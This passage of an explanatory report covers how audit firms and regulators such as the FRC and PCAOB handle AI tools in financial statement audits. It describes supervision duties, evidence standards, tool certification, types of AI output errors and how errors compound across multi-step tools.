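# Showing human control over AI tools in financial statement audits

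## Audits, the people who answer for them, and the AI tools they use

A financial statement audit is an independent examination of an organisation's accounts that ends in a written opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. The organisation's directors prepare the accounts, and an outside accounting firm tests them and publishes its opinion alongside them. This gives shareholders, lenders and others who cannot inspect the books some reason to rely on the figures. By late 2026, the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, had all added AI to the software their staff use for audits. The people who sign the opinion remain answerable for it, however much of the work AI does.

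### What an audit promises

The opinion offers reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is an error or omission, whether accidental or fraudulent, and it is material if it could plausibly change a decision that someone makes based on the accounts. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not certainty, because auditors usually test samples, many figures in the accounts are estimates (such as how much of its lending a bank will never recover), and people who commit fraud try to hide it. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), applies the same reasoning to AI tools. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) treats a firm's tolerance for errors in a tool's output as a matter of professional judgement, in part because audits "provide reasonable, not absolute, assurance".

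An audit starts with risk assessment. The team learns how the business makes its money, reads board minutes and major contracts, studies the company's internal controls (a second signature on large payments, for example), and works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. Testing comes next. Auditors match recorded expenses to invoices, ask banks to confirm balances, recalculate estimates, and examine unusual journals, which are individual entries in the company's ledger. To conclude, the team adds up the misstatements it has found, asks management to correct them, and decides whether it has enough evidence of good enough quality. The report comes last and gives a clean opinion, a qualified or adverse one, or no opinion if the auditor could not get the evidence. In practice the order is looser, and a surprise during testing sends the team back to its risk assessment. At every stage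 the auditors write working papers, which make up the audit file. The file is most of what an outsider sees of the work.

The profession has a simple model of what can go wrong. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on financial statements that contain a material misstatement. Two things have to happen together for that: the misstatement has to be there, and the auditor has to miss it. Hence the multiplication:

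**Audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk**

The risk of material misstatement is the chance that the accounts are materially wrong before the auditor does anything. It has two components of its own. Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to error or fraud if one ignores the company's controls, and control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent or catch the problem. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss a material misstatement that exists. Written out in full:

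**Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Auditors can assess inherent risk and control risk but cannot change them, because they belong to the company. Auditors can change only detection risk, so a high risk of material misstatement calls for more testing, stronger evidence or more experienced people. Few firms use the formula to calculate risk numerically. Teams more often grade each term in words such as "high" or "low" and use the model to judge how much work is enough.

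An AI tool's errors can affect both detection risk and the auditor's assessment of the company's own risk. If the tool overlooks a doubtful contract during testing, detection risk goes up. If it summarizes the board minutes poorly, the company's risk stays the same, but the auditor underestimates it and plans too little testing.

### Who signs and who decides

Staff auditors do most of the testing and sign off the working papers they prepare. A more senior colleague signs as reviewer. The engagement partner is responsible for an individual audit and its report, and decides whether the evidence supports the opinion. In the UK this person is the Responsible Individual, who signs the report by name on the firm's behalf. In the US the firm signs the report and names the partner in a separate public filing.

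For audits of listed companies, and some others, the firm also appoints an engagement quality reviewer, a qualified person outside the engagement team who evaluates the team's significant judgements before the firm issues the report. The reviewer can delay the report, but the partner remains responsible for the opinion.

Two other groups are closely involved with AI in audits but never sign an audit opinion. The first is a firm's central technical team, which writes the audit methodology and builds or buys the tools. It also certifies them, which means testing each tool and approving it for staff to use for a stated purpose. The FRC wrote its 2026 guidance for this team, not for the partner on a particular audit. The second group is the regulator. After firms have issued their reports, inspectors from the FRC, or in the US from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), select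 audits, read the files, question the audit team and decide whether the work met the binding standards. They can refer serious failures for enforcement.

These people differ greatly in how directly they see the software's output. A staff auditor can compare the output with the source document. The partner may see only a working paper that draws on it. The quality reviewer sees the judgements based on that working paper, and the inspector sees whatever records remain in the file, perhaps a year later.

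### Generative AI, agentic AI and the human in the loop

This report follows the FRC's definitions of the main terms because they are precise. Generative AI systems produce content in response to prompts, using patterns learned from large sets of training data. For audit purposes, the FRC narrows the term to large language models, which process and write text, and systems that combine these models with other software.

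The FRC defines agentic AI systems as systems that coordinate and run multiple tasks or software components in pursuit of a goal, with some autonomy. Their distinguishing feature is that they can work through several steps without a human instruction for each one. Typically, a language model acts as the orchestrator. It interprets the goal, breaks it into steps, passes the steps to other components and combines the results. Designers decide how much of this the model does, from devising its own plan to carrying out a sequence they wrote in full. The FRC considers that more autonomy often makes a system more flexible and may also increase risk.

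A human in the loop is a person who "directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs at runtime", meaning while the system is in use, so a specialist who tested the tool six months earlier does not count. With a non-agentic tool, the person prompts each action and reviews the result as appropriate. With an agentic tool, the person may set the goal, supply information and step in at control points, which are defined moments when the tool needs a human check or decision. The FRC uses "review" for a check of the final output and "oversight" for supervision of a multi-step tool while it runs, including checks of its intermediate output.

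The definition specifies where in the process a person acts, but not how carefully they must check. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading has still authorised the action. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a problem for people who are already in the loop.

### Drafting is not the same as ranking

Tools also differ in whether they draft or select, a distinction that is separate from the first and probably matters more for human control. Drafting tools summarise documents, write memos and fill in working papers. Others rank or select journals, contracts or risks, and so determine which ones an auditor will look at. Ranking tools need not be generative, since software that scores unusual transactions can also rank them.

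The FRC illustrates both with a hypothetical firm whose drafting tool summarises board minutes. The tool cuts the minutes into labelled passages, summarises each meeting, searches the whole year for themes that no single meeting would reveal, and merges the results into one summary with citations. The auditor then reads the minutes as well, using the summary to decide where to focus, and can check the summary against them.

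The ranking tool scores sales contracts for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly. A language model extracts terms that may indicate this risk, such as refunds or contingent payments, and evaluates the ones that need interpretation. A separate component then calculates each contract's score. Contracts that score above a set threshold become the sample that the auditor tests. The auditor considers whether the result fits their understanding of the company, but the firm's method does not require anyone to check each contract's classification.

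A reviewer can usually find a mistake in a draft. An invented sentence is visible on the page, and an omission comes to light if the reviewer reads the source. Ranking mistakes are harder to find because the auditor never sees a risky contract that the tool scored too low. Testing the selected contracts, however carefully, gives at best an indirect hint of the one left out. The main concern with a ranking tool is therefore recall, the share of the items it should find that it does find.

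Real products will often both draft and select. Journal of Accountancy's *How AI is transforming the audit* describes a set of agents that Citrin Cooperman, a New York accounting firm, expected to have soon. The agents would fill in a working paper from the client's ledger, send a confirmation request to the bank, compare the bank's reply with the working paper and alert a person if the two disagreed. The first step is drafting, and the last is selection because only the balances the software flags would go to a person.

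### What the large firms have deployed

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (July 2024) draws on staff conversations with the US members of the global networks and several other firms with more than 100 public-company clients each. The outreach was limited and not a systematic survey, though these firms together audited most of the US market by value. They were using generative AI mainly for administration and research, such as writing first drafts of memos and presentations and searching the firm's own accounting and auditing guidance. Some firms barred it from audit procedures altogether because they worried about data privacy and unreliable output. It might in future help them summarise legal documents, assess risks and check that disclosures were complete.

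Much of that future list has since appeared in product announcements. KPMG (2025) announced agents for expense vouching (matching a recorded expense to its supporting documents), for accrued expenses, and for the search for unrecorded liabilities (debts the company has left out of its accounts). These are substantive procedures, the tests that produce audit evidence, and some firms had barred generative AI from such work a year earlier. The same release included a tool to help auditors complete disclosure checklists.

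In April 2026, EY announced a system of multiple AI agents in EY Canvas, its global audit platform, and said this put AI into all phases of the audit (EY, 2026). It expects the technology to support every audit activity from start to finish by 2028. In June, Deloitte announced a network of agents in its own platform, Omnia, for nearly 85,000 audit and assurance staff. *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) lists the agents' tasks, which include identifying possible risk factors, extracting data, analysing evidence, drafting documentation and "developing preliminary conclusions for professionals to review".

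PwC has a tool called Evidence Match for payables, receivables, fixed assets and cash. In CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's next generation audit* (2025), Shawn Panson, who leads the transformation of the firm's US assurance practice, said the firm hoped to have an end-to-end process with AI built in for calendar 2026 audits. According to PwC Australia's *AI-native audit*, every audit client there will have the full version by 2028.

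KPMG has publicly gone furthest towards letting software choose and start the steps of an audit. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) reported in April that the firm planned to pilot orchestration agents in work on physical assets and revenue. These agents choose other agents for a task and launch the next steps. On 17 November KPMG (2026) launched a US product, KPMG Clara intelligence, in which auditors direct and review workflows that agents coordinate.

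In a larger experiment reported that same week, KPMG completed an AI-driven audit of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized UK-listed companies, and ran it alongside a conventional audit (Umesh, 2026, *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*). Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior staff spent four months building more than 100 agents, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*. KPMG said the technology produced better questions than its own accountants did about some aspects of the client's finances, but people still had to intervene, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). The result is interesting, but it comes from one company, and KPMG was assessing its own work. Because a conventional audit ran in parallel, nobody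 had to base an audit opinion on the agents alone.

All of this should be read with some caution, since most of it comes from firms with something to sell. In November 2026, the FRC warned firms against overhyping their AI to win additional work from clients (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*). EY's announcement refers to "extensive and successful testing" but includes no results. Its figures of 130,000 professionals and 160,000 engagements measure the platform's reach, not the number of audits in which an agent did anything important.

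Still, it is clear enough that since 2024 firms have moved from using AI for first drafts and research to using it in audit procedures, and from single prompts to chains of steps. What they say about who is responsible has hardly changed. In 2024 some firms told PCAOB staff that whoever used a generative tool was still responsible for the results, and that supervisors should review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other. PwC's *Experience beyond numbers* likewise describes professionals as "directing, supervising, and reviewing the work".

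The work that audit supervisors review has changed. In 2024, a supervisor would typically have read a memo by a colleague who knew the evidence and had some help with the wording. If an AI agent has extracted the data, analysed it, drafted the working paper and proposed the conclusion, the supervisor may be the first person to think about the matter.

A good record of the software's activity does not show who did the thinking. KPMG advertises a "glass-box" system in which agents document their reasoning at every step. Such a log should help an inspector retrace how the tool reached its answer, but it does not show whether the auditor read it, doubted any of it, or would have reached a different view from the same documents. The sign-off on a working paper has the same weakness, because it looks the same whether the auditor thought for an hour or ten seconds. A firm therefore has to work out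 what evidence would show an outsider that a person, not the tool, made the judgement.

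## Identifying the rules a firm must satisfy

An inspector judges an audit against the standards that applied when the team did the work, so those standards determine what a firm must show. The main ones contain no separate rules for AI. Firms, engagement partners and staff have the same duties whether a person or a tool reads a client's contracts, but using AI changes what people have to do to meet those duties.

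The standards a firm must follow depend on the company it is auditing. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which govern individual audits, and International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1), which governs the firm as a whole. These are binding only in countries that adopt them. The FRC has adopted them for the UK, with its own additions. In the US, the PCAOB writes the standards for public company audits, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, writes the standards for private company audits. A London firm whose client has shares listed in New York may have to satisfy both UK and PCAOB standards.

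The verbs in these texts indicate how binding each provision is. In an ISA, "shall" marks a requirement, and the application material that follows explains the requirement without adding to it. In the American standards, "must" marks an unconditional requirement. "Should" is nearly as strong, because an auditor may depart from it only in rare cases and has to show that the alternative achieved the same objective. In a guidance paper, "should" does not impose this obligation.

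| Duty | International and UK | US public companies | US private companies | What a person must do when AI did part of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage the firm's tools | ISQM 1 | QC 1000 | SQMS 1 | Firm leaders make sure that the tool suits its use and that staff maintain and use it properly |
| Direct, supervise and review | ISA 220 (Revised) | AS 1201 | AU-C 220 | The partner and other supervisors direct the people who use the tool and review the work those people base on it |
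| Obtain evidence | ISA 500 | AS 1105 | AU-C 500 | An auditor judges whether the information is relevant and reliable enough to support a conclusion |
| Respond to the risks of misstatement | ISA 330 | AS 2301 | AU-C 330 | An auditor designs tests that address the risk and follows up what they turn up |

### Tools are resources, and people make up the team

ISQM 1 requires a firm to set quality objectives, then identify and respond to the risks of not meeting them. One compulsory objective is to obtain or develop, implement, maintain and use appropriate technological resources. Another covers resources from outside providers, so a firm that licenses an AI feature from a software vendor still has to decide whether the feature is suitable. The person with ultimate responsibility for the firm's quality management system, usually the chief executive or managing partner, must evaluate the system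 at least once a year.

The application material lists what a firm may consider when it adopts software: whether the input data are complete, whether the application works as designed, whether its output suits the intended purpose, and whether client data stay confidential. It also says that a firm may ban an application until someone has established that it works and approved it. Most large firms have a certification process of this kind, but the standard requires only that they meet the objective, by a method they choose. QC 1000 and the AICPA's Statement on Quality Management Standards No. 1 (SQMS 1) have similar objectives for technology.

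ISA 220 (Revised) makes the engagement partner responsible for quality on an individual audit. The partner must be involved enough throughout the audit to have a basis for deciding whether the significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. The partner must also determine that the team has suitable resources, take responsibility for directing and supervising its members and reviewing their work, and read the documentation on significant matters. Before dating the report, the partner must be satisfied that the evidence is sufficient and appropriate, based on reading the file and talking to the team. A partner who has seen only the conclusion an AI agent proposed would struggle to meet any of these requirements.

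By definition, the engagement team consists of partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures. Software is not an individual, so an AI agent cannot be a team member whose work the partner supervises in the ordinary way. It is a resource, and the person who used it performed the procedure. If an agent matches 3,000 invoices to the ledger and a second-year auditor signs the working paper, then on this reading the second-year did the matching and has to know enough about it to answer for it. The manager then reviews the second-year's work, including the decision to rely on the agent.

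Under AS 1201, the PCAOB's supervision standard, supervisors should tell team members what their responsibilities are, have them raise significant issues, and review their work to evaluate whether they performed and documented it, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The supervision needed depends partly on the risk of misstatement and on each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. That last factor is hard to apply to AI. A manager learns over a few months which juniors are careful, but a tool can be reliable on one kind of contract and poor on another, and the manager may be unable to tell without the firm's test results.

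The application material in ISA 220 lists automation bias as a possible obstacle to professional scepticism, the questioning attitude that auditors must keep up throughout an audit. Neither ISA 220 nor the American standards give a figure for how much checking is enough.

### What the evidence rules ask of a person

ISA 500 requires auditors to design procedures that will produce sufficient appropriate evidence, and to consider whether the information they use is relevant and reliable. If the company produced the information, auditors must evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the purpose, which can mean testing its accuracy and completeness. If two sources conflict, or there is reason to doubt one of them, auditors must decide what further work to do.

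The auditor needs to evaluate both the information that goes into an AI tool and the output, because a tool can accurately summarise a doctored contract or misread a genuine one. A summary of the board minutes does not corroborate the minutes, because it adds no information to them.

The same standard requires auditors to select items for testing by a method that is effective for the purpose. Its application material adds that testing specific items, rather than a representative sample, provides no evidence about the rest of the population. This applies directly to the FRC's contract-scoring tool, although it was written with manual selection in mind. The team therefore needs another reason to be comfortable with the contracts below the threshold.

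AICPA standards are similarly neutral about technology, neither requiring nor precluding automated tools and techniques, according to Ho's report on the institute's October 2025 questions and answers, *AICPA Issues Technical Q&As on Technology Use in Financial Statement Audits*. Auditors must still be involved and exercise judgement and scepticism at every phase. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, concludes that an AI-generated exception report or a dashboard showing green is not sufficient appropriate evidence on its own.

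Ethics rules also place a duty on the individual accountant. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants revised its code in 2023 to address technology, with effect from December 2024. An accountant who intends to use the output of technology must determine whether that use is appropriate for the intended purpose. Relevant factors include how heavily the accountant will rely on the output, whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose, and whether the accountant can understand and explain it or has access to someone who can. The firm's certification helps, but the accountant must still make the decision. The code also covers confidentiality and the threat to independence when a firm supplies technology to an audit client.

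The code, like the ISAs, is binding only where a national body or regulator adopts it. UK auditors must also follow the FRC's own Ethical Standard on independence. Auditors of US public companies must follow SEC and PCAOB ethics and independence rules, and the AICPA has its own code.

### The US amendments on technology-assisted analysis

The US has the closest thing to a binding rule written for modern audit tools. The PCAOB (2024) amended AS 1105, on evidence, and AS 2301, on responses to risk, to address technology-assisted analysis of electronic information. According to a later PCAOB summary, the board was concerned that auditors using such analysis might issue a report without enough evidence to support it. The changes apply to all audits under PCAOB standards for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2024), so they first affect the 2026 audit for companies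 with a calendar year-end.

The most important change for AI is that auditors who use technology-assisted analysis in a test of details (a test of individual transactions or balances) must investigate the items it identifies. According to CalCPA, the purpose is to determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or control deficiencies.

Suppose a tool compares every sales invoice with shipping records and bank receipts and finds 212 invoices with no matching shipment. The audit team may suspect that most are timing differences, but it still has to investigate them. It also has to consider them as a group, since many small mismatches with one cause could add up to a material error or reveal a broken control. Ho reports that the AICPA's questions and answers for private companies include a very similar revenue example, in which every unmatched item is a potential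 misstatement to investigate.

This duty begins only when the tool flags an item. It helps prevent auditors from dismissing flagged items without proper review, but it doesn't help them catch risky items the tool missed.

Another amendment covers procedures that serve two purposes, which the SEC summarises as a duty to achieve each objective of the procedure. The rule is in paragraph .14 of AS 1105, according to the Federal Register order approving the changes. For example, an auditor might run one analysis of all the year's journals both to identify risks and to gather evidence about the balances. An auditor who has used a tool to identify risks therefore cannot simply relabel its output as a completed test. The amendments also emphasise controls over information technology and the need for data detailed enough to be relevant.

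Paragraph .10A of AS 1105 has caused the most trouble. It covers electronic information that the company received from outside and gave to the auditor, such as a customer's purchase order or a bank statement. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then either test whether the company changed it or test the controls over it. Using an AI tool to extract figures correctly from 10,000 of these documents does not by itself meet the requirement.

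In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents US public company auditors, told the PCAOB that its member firms still had questions about the paragraph and that some doubted they could comply. The PCAOB responded with a policy statement on 18 September and staff guidance with worked examples on 1 October (Center for Audit Quality, *Public Policy and Technical Alert*, 2025).

The amendments cover technology-assisted analysis in general. They are not an AI standard and do not govern how a firm approves or manages AI tools. CalCPA also points out that there is no formal safe harbour, meaning that no set of steps guarantees a firm's use of AI will satisfy the PCAOB.

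### QC 1000 takes effect in December 2026

QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard on a firm's system of quality control, covers firm-level control of tools. It replaces standards that the AICPA developed decades ago and the PCAOB took over in 2003 as a temporary measure (Federal Register, 2024). The SEC approved the original text in September 2024, to take effect in December 2025. The PCAOB then postponed that date by a year (Federal Register, 2025) and in June 2026 asked for comments on possible amendments (PCAOB, 2026).

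The PCAOB adopted a lighter version of the standard on 9 September 2026. Firms may now choose the date of their annual evaluation, which the original fixed at 30 September. The PCAOB also announced that the evaluation's possible conclusions are closer to those in other quality management standards, and that firms must keep the system's documentation for five years instead of seven. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

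The amendments changed how firms evaluate and document the quality control system but kept the duty to manage technology. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Q&As Related to Quality Control Standard* (2026) notes that the PCAOB's August 2026 questions and answers on implementing the standard cover technological resources, among other topics. QC 1000 may also become more prominent than its predecessors. Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB finalizes simplified quality control amendments* describes the September vote as setting the stage for inspections that focus on quality control, which would naturally cover a firm's central decisions about AI.

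### Guidance, in order of authority

Guidance shows how a regulator or professional body interprets the binding text. Ignoring it is not in itself a breach, but a firm that does so should expect to explain what it did instead.

For UK audits, the FRC's papers matter most because the FRC also sets the standards and inspects the firms. It published an overview of AI in audit in June 2025 and a more detailed paper on generative and agentic tools in March 2026. Both are non-prescriptive. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC describes the March paper as codifying good practice and leaves the nature and extent of safeguards to professional judgement. It was not responding to failures it had found. It stresses that firms and Responsible Individuals remain accountable, as before, and encourages firms to consider how AI fits into their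 duties under ISQM (UK) 1. The FRC also calls the paper a conceptual foundation for its future work, so later FRC publications will probably use its vocabulary.

The AICPA's practice aid of October 2026 has less authority. The institute's own standards give practice aids no authoritative status, though they are useful for understanding the rules. Its technical questions and answers have the same standing. One section of the aid deals with companies' use of AI in financial reporting and the other with auditors' use of it. Bacudo (2026) reports in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that engagement partners are expected to understand the tools in use, confirm that the firm has approved them and ensure that staff use them correctly. The aid also covers the team's competence and planning for the intended use of AI on a particular audit. Much of this restates in practical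 terms what the quality management standards already require, so a partner who disregards those parts may well breach a binding rule. The institute plans to add more questions and answers.

The PCAOB's planned staff guidance ranks lowest for now because it does not yet exist. The PCAOB lists it as under consideration, with one part on how a company's use of the technology affects the audit and another on auditors' own use. Staff guidance sets out the staff's views and cannot amend a standard. But once published, it would probably matter more to auditors of US public companies than anything from the AICPA, because the PCAOB inspects those auditors.

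### What "super intelligence" means on the PCAOB's page

The PCAOB's page calls the subject of this planned guidance "super intelligence", or SI. AI developers usually use that term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains. The tools auditors use to read leases are not superintelligence in that sense.

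On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In late November Trump said that the SEC planned to make the term mandatory (Bramwell, 2026, *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*). Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" as of 6 December.

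The PCAOB does not define "super intelligence" (SI) on its page. It lists SI beside data analytics and automation as something that auditors and companies "increasingly use", and elsewhere on the page it still refers to generative artificial intelligence. SI therefore probably means AI in the ordinary sense, including the tools that firms already have. A firm should treat the guidance as covering its current tools, and anyone looking for American rules now has to search under both names.

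The SEC has also adopted the term. On 3 December it published a statement by its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, titled "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", which Targeted News Service reproduced in part. The statement was addressed to company management, not auditors. Management cannot pass responsibility for the accounts to a technology supplier, according to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026). Hohl called for more human review while a system's reliability is unproven. He accepted that companies might later stop verifying every output in real time, provided human oversight continues.

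That position is more flexible than "a person checks everything", but it shouldn't be applied to audits, where the PCAOB's standards govern. Hohl's office also asks auditors how they use AI to improve the quality of individual audits and to monitor their systems of quality control, according to an interview Hohl gave KPMG.

### Other countries

Most other large audit markets build on the international standards, so the duties in ISA 220 and ISA 500 reach well beyond the UK.

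| Country or territory | Main audit regulator | Basis of its auditing standards |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian Public Accountability Board | Adopts the ISAs as Canadian Auditing Standards |
| Netherlands | Authority for the Financial Markets | National standards based on the ISAs |
| Australia | Australian Securities and Investments Commission | Based on the ISAs, with the force of law for company audits |
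| Singapore | Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority | Based on the ISAs |
| Hong Kong | Accounting and Financial Reporting Council | Based on the ISAs |
| Japan | Financial Services Agency and its audit oversight board | National standards kept broadly in line with the ISAs |
| India | National Financial Reporting Authority | National standards modelled on the ISAs |

Local additions and start dates differ. A firm in any of these places that audits a US-listed company must also follow PCAOB standards for that audit.

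The UK's FRC described its March 2026 paper as the first guidance on generative and agentic AI from any audit regulator. If that is right, a firm in Toronto or Tokyo at that point had the general standards but no guidance from its own regulator on applying them to these tools. The FRC's paper has no legal standing outside the UK. But because it interprets the UK's auditing standards, firms in countries with nearly the same standards can use its reasoning more easily than American firms can.

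International bodies offer limited help. In 2021, before generative AI reached audit work, the IAASB published non-authoritative questions and answers on the risk of relying too much on automated tools. It proposed a revised ISA 500 in 2022, partly to account for technology, and later combined that work with a wider project on evidence and responses to risk. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) brings national regulators together but cannot make rules for firms.

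### Whether AI needs rules of its own

Participants in this debate disagree about how much the existing standards leave unspecified and who should bear the risk of misinterpreting them. Few are asking for a binding AI standard right away.

Audit firms largely believe that existing standards do not prevent them from using AI, according to CalCPA, but the PCAOB has never formally confirmed this. When the PCAOB asked for views on its strategy in March 2026, major firms pressed it to act, and commenters wanted clear, principles-based guidance. Guidance benefits firms because it makes inspectors less likely to reject a method a firm has already paid to build, and it adds no new duty.

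Some PCAOB members have made the same case. Christina Ho said in November 2025 that firms need guidance on model validation, documentation and quality control, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). A speech published as PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025) warned that unclear standards could push firms back to less effective manual methods only because those feel safer for compliance. It proposed faster standard-setting, with trials before formal adoption, and training for inspectors.

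Another board member was more worried about how AI affects auditors. In the speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, published by the PCAOB, the member rejected a "wait and see approach" and suggested that "human-in-the-lead" might be a better aim than human in the loop. The member cited research in which university students who used language models put in less mental effort and reasoned less well than students who used ordinary search. The finding is only suggestive, because students writing assignments are in a different position from auditors, who can lose their licences. Still, it points to a problem that clearer permission to use AI would not solve. Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, reports that the PCAOB's current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is more optimistic and expects AI to strengthen accounting, though it will be able to do only part of an auditor's job.

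*CII Comments on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* (Lynn, 2026) reports that the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, wants the PCAOB to keep considering guidance, changes to standards or other action as the use of technology grows. By contrast, the SEC's *Statement in Support of Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments* expresses the traditional view that the duty to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence is the same with or without technology.

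Responses to the FRC's paper suggest that detailed guidance also leaves questions open. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) collected views from people at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales and at one firm, RSM UK. The contributors found the paper useful, but some auditors had told RSM's Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna that it was dense. Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, was disappointed that automation bias got only one paragraph and wanted more on what to ask vendors. Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics, thought the paper gave too little detail for small firms, which have no in-house technology specialists and depend on outside suppliers.

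For now, the PCAOB has chosen to address AI through guidance and research. *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) reported in October that, after its first public consultation on the agenda, the PCAOB has no standard-setting project devoted to AI. Technology comes up in other projects, such as the one on fraud, and in a general research project on data and technology that could lead to new standards. Firms have also had a formal process for consulting the PCAOB since June, according to *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process* (Hagy, 2026).

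That order seems defensible. The PCAOB had to explain paragraph .10A, which covers electronic documents, twice before it took effect. This shows the risk of drafting too early, and AI tools change much faster than electronic documents do. But the general standards have gaps. They tie supervision to the skills of human team members, and they require an effective way of selecting items without indicating how many misses would make an AI tool's selection ineffective. Until someone fills those gaps, each firm has to set its own limits and be ready to defend them.

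## Defining a use, testing the tool and approving it

Before a firm can set limits for an AI tool, it has to decide what it is approving. Under the FRC's 2026 guidance, certification applies to a tool in the context of a use case, not to the tool alone. The same language model can translate a Portuguese loan agreement, search contracts for leases and draft a memo on whether a customer will pay its debts. It may do the translation well and the memo badly, so an audit team would learn very little from a single approval of the model.

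### How widely to define the use

Suppose a firm wants a tool to find break options in English-language leases of UK commercial property. A break option lets the tenant leave early, and it matters because the lease liability in the tenant's accounts depends on how long the tenant expects to stay. The firm can collect several hundred such leases, ask property specialists to mark the break options, and compare the tool's answers with theirs.

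If the firm instead defines the use as "summarising client contracts", its tests have to cover employment agreements, software licences, construction contracts and whatever else staff might upload. A contract often has no single correct summary, so the specialists also have to agree on which omissions matter. The FRC notes that broad definitions may mean fewer certifications, but that each may take more work to give the same assurance. Some tests can support more than one approval, for example a test of software that two tools both use to read scanned pages.

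Firms should avoid giving a tool broad approval based on narrow tests. Staff who see that the tool is approved for contracts may use it on a kind of contract that nobody tested, and the output may still look good. The FRC's factsheet on the guidance gives a similar example of misuse, in which someone relies on plausible output from a tool designed for a different task.

A useful definition therefore specifies the task, the documents and kinds of client the tool may be used for, and the staff who may use it. It must also cover how the team will use the output. An auditor who uses a list of break options to decide which leases to read first needs less from the tool than one who puts the list in the file as evidence of the lease terms.

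### Three risks to audit quality

The FRC divides the risks into deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology. Its guidance focuses on the quality of individual audits, so it leaves out other risks, such as cyberattacks and the gradual loss of staff expertise.

Output is deficient when the tool's answer is itself wrong or inadequate. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to compare each of a company's controls separately with set criteria and then combine the results, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. If the controls all depend on the same overworked finance manager, the overall assessment will be too favourable even though the tool followed its instructions.

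Auditors can misuse a tool even when its output is sound. The FRC describes a tool that checks contracts for leases and summarises the lease terms it finds. In this example, an auditor mistakes the output for a summary of the whole contract, and so never looks for obligations that call for a provision, an amount the company must record for a likely future cost.

A firm's methodology, its instructions for carrying out an audit, can be non-compliant even if the tool works and staff use it as directed. Suppose a firm lets its teams replace a manual test of 60 sales invoices with an AI scan of all 40,000. The scan may only compare amounts and dates, whereas the auditor used to inspect signed delivery notes. The FRC warns that results for a whole population can be less conclusive about each item in it, and that it may be impossible to compare the two kinds of evidence numerically. The scan doesn't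 have to be as persuasive as the manual test, but the firm goes wrong if it overestimates how persuasive the scan is and the audit as a whole then falls short of the standards.

Deficient output comes in five kinds. The examples below imagine a tool that summarises a client's loan agreement.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model invents information | The summary includes a profit target that the agreement does not contain |
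| Omission | Information that belongs in the output is absent | The summary leaves out a clause that makes the loan repayable if the company defaults on another debt |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents meaning, emphasis or implications | The lender "may" waive a breach, but the summary has the lender agreeing to waive it |
| Faulty reasoning | The conclusion is illogical or lacks support | The tool treats the loan as long-term because it falls due in 2030, although a breach has already made it repayable on demand |
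| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or an earlier output without good reason | The interest rate is 6.5% in one paragraph and 5.6% in another |

Some of these faults come from limits in the model. For example, it can process only so much text at once, so it may miss details in a very long file. Others come from how people use the tool. An auditor who asks for a summary without further instructions may get one that shortens every part equally, including the most important pages. An auditor who uploads last year's memo as background may cause the tool to rely on facts that are no longer true. A certification test that uses only tidy documents and expert prompts will miss these problems.

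### How errors grow along a chain

Many tools pass work through several components: one reads the document, another extracts terms, a model evaluates them and a calculator adds up the results. Suppose there are five steps and each is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that the whole chain is right is

**0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904**

so roughly one result in ten contains an error. With ten steps it is nearly one in five.

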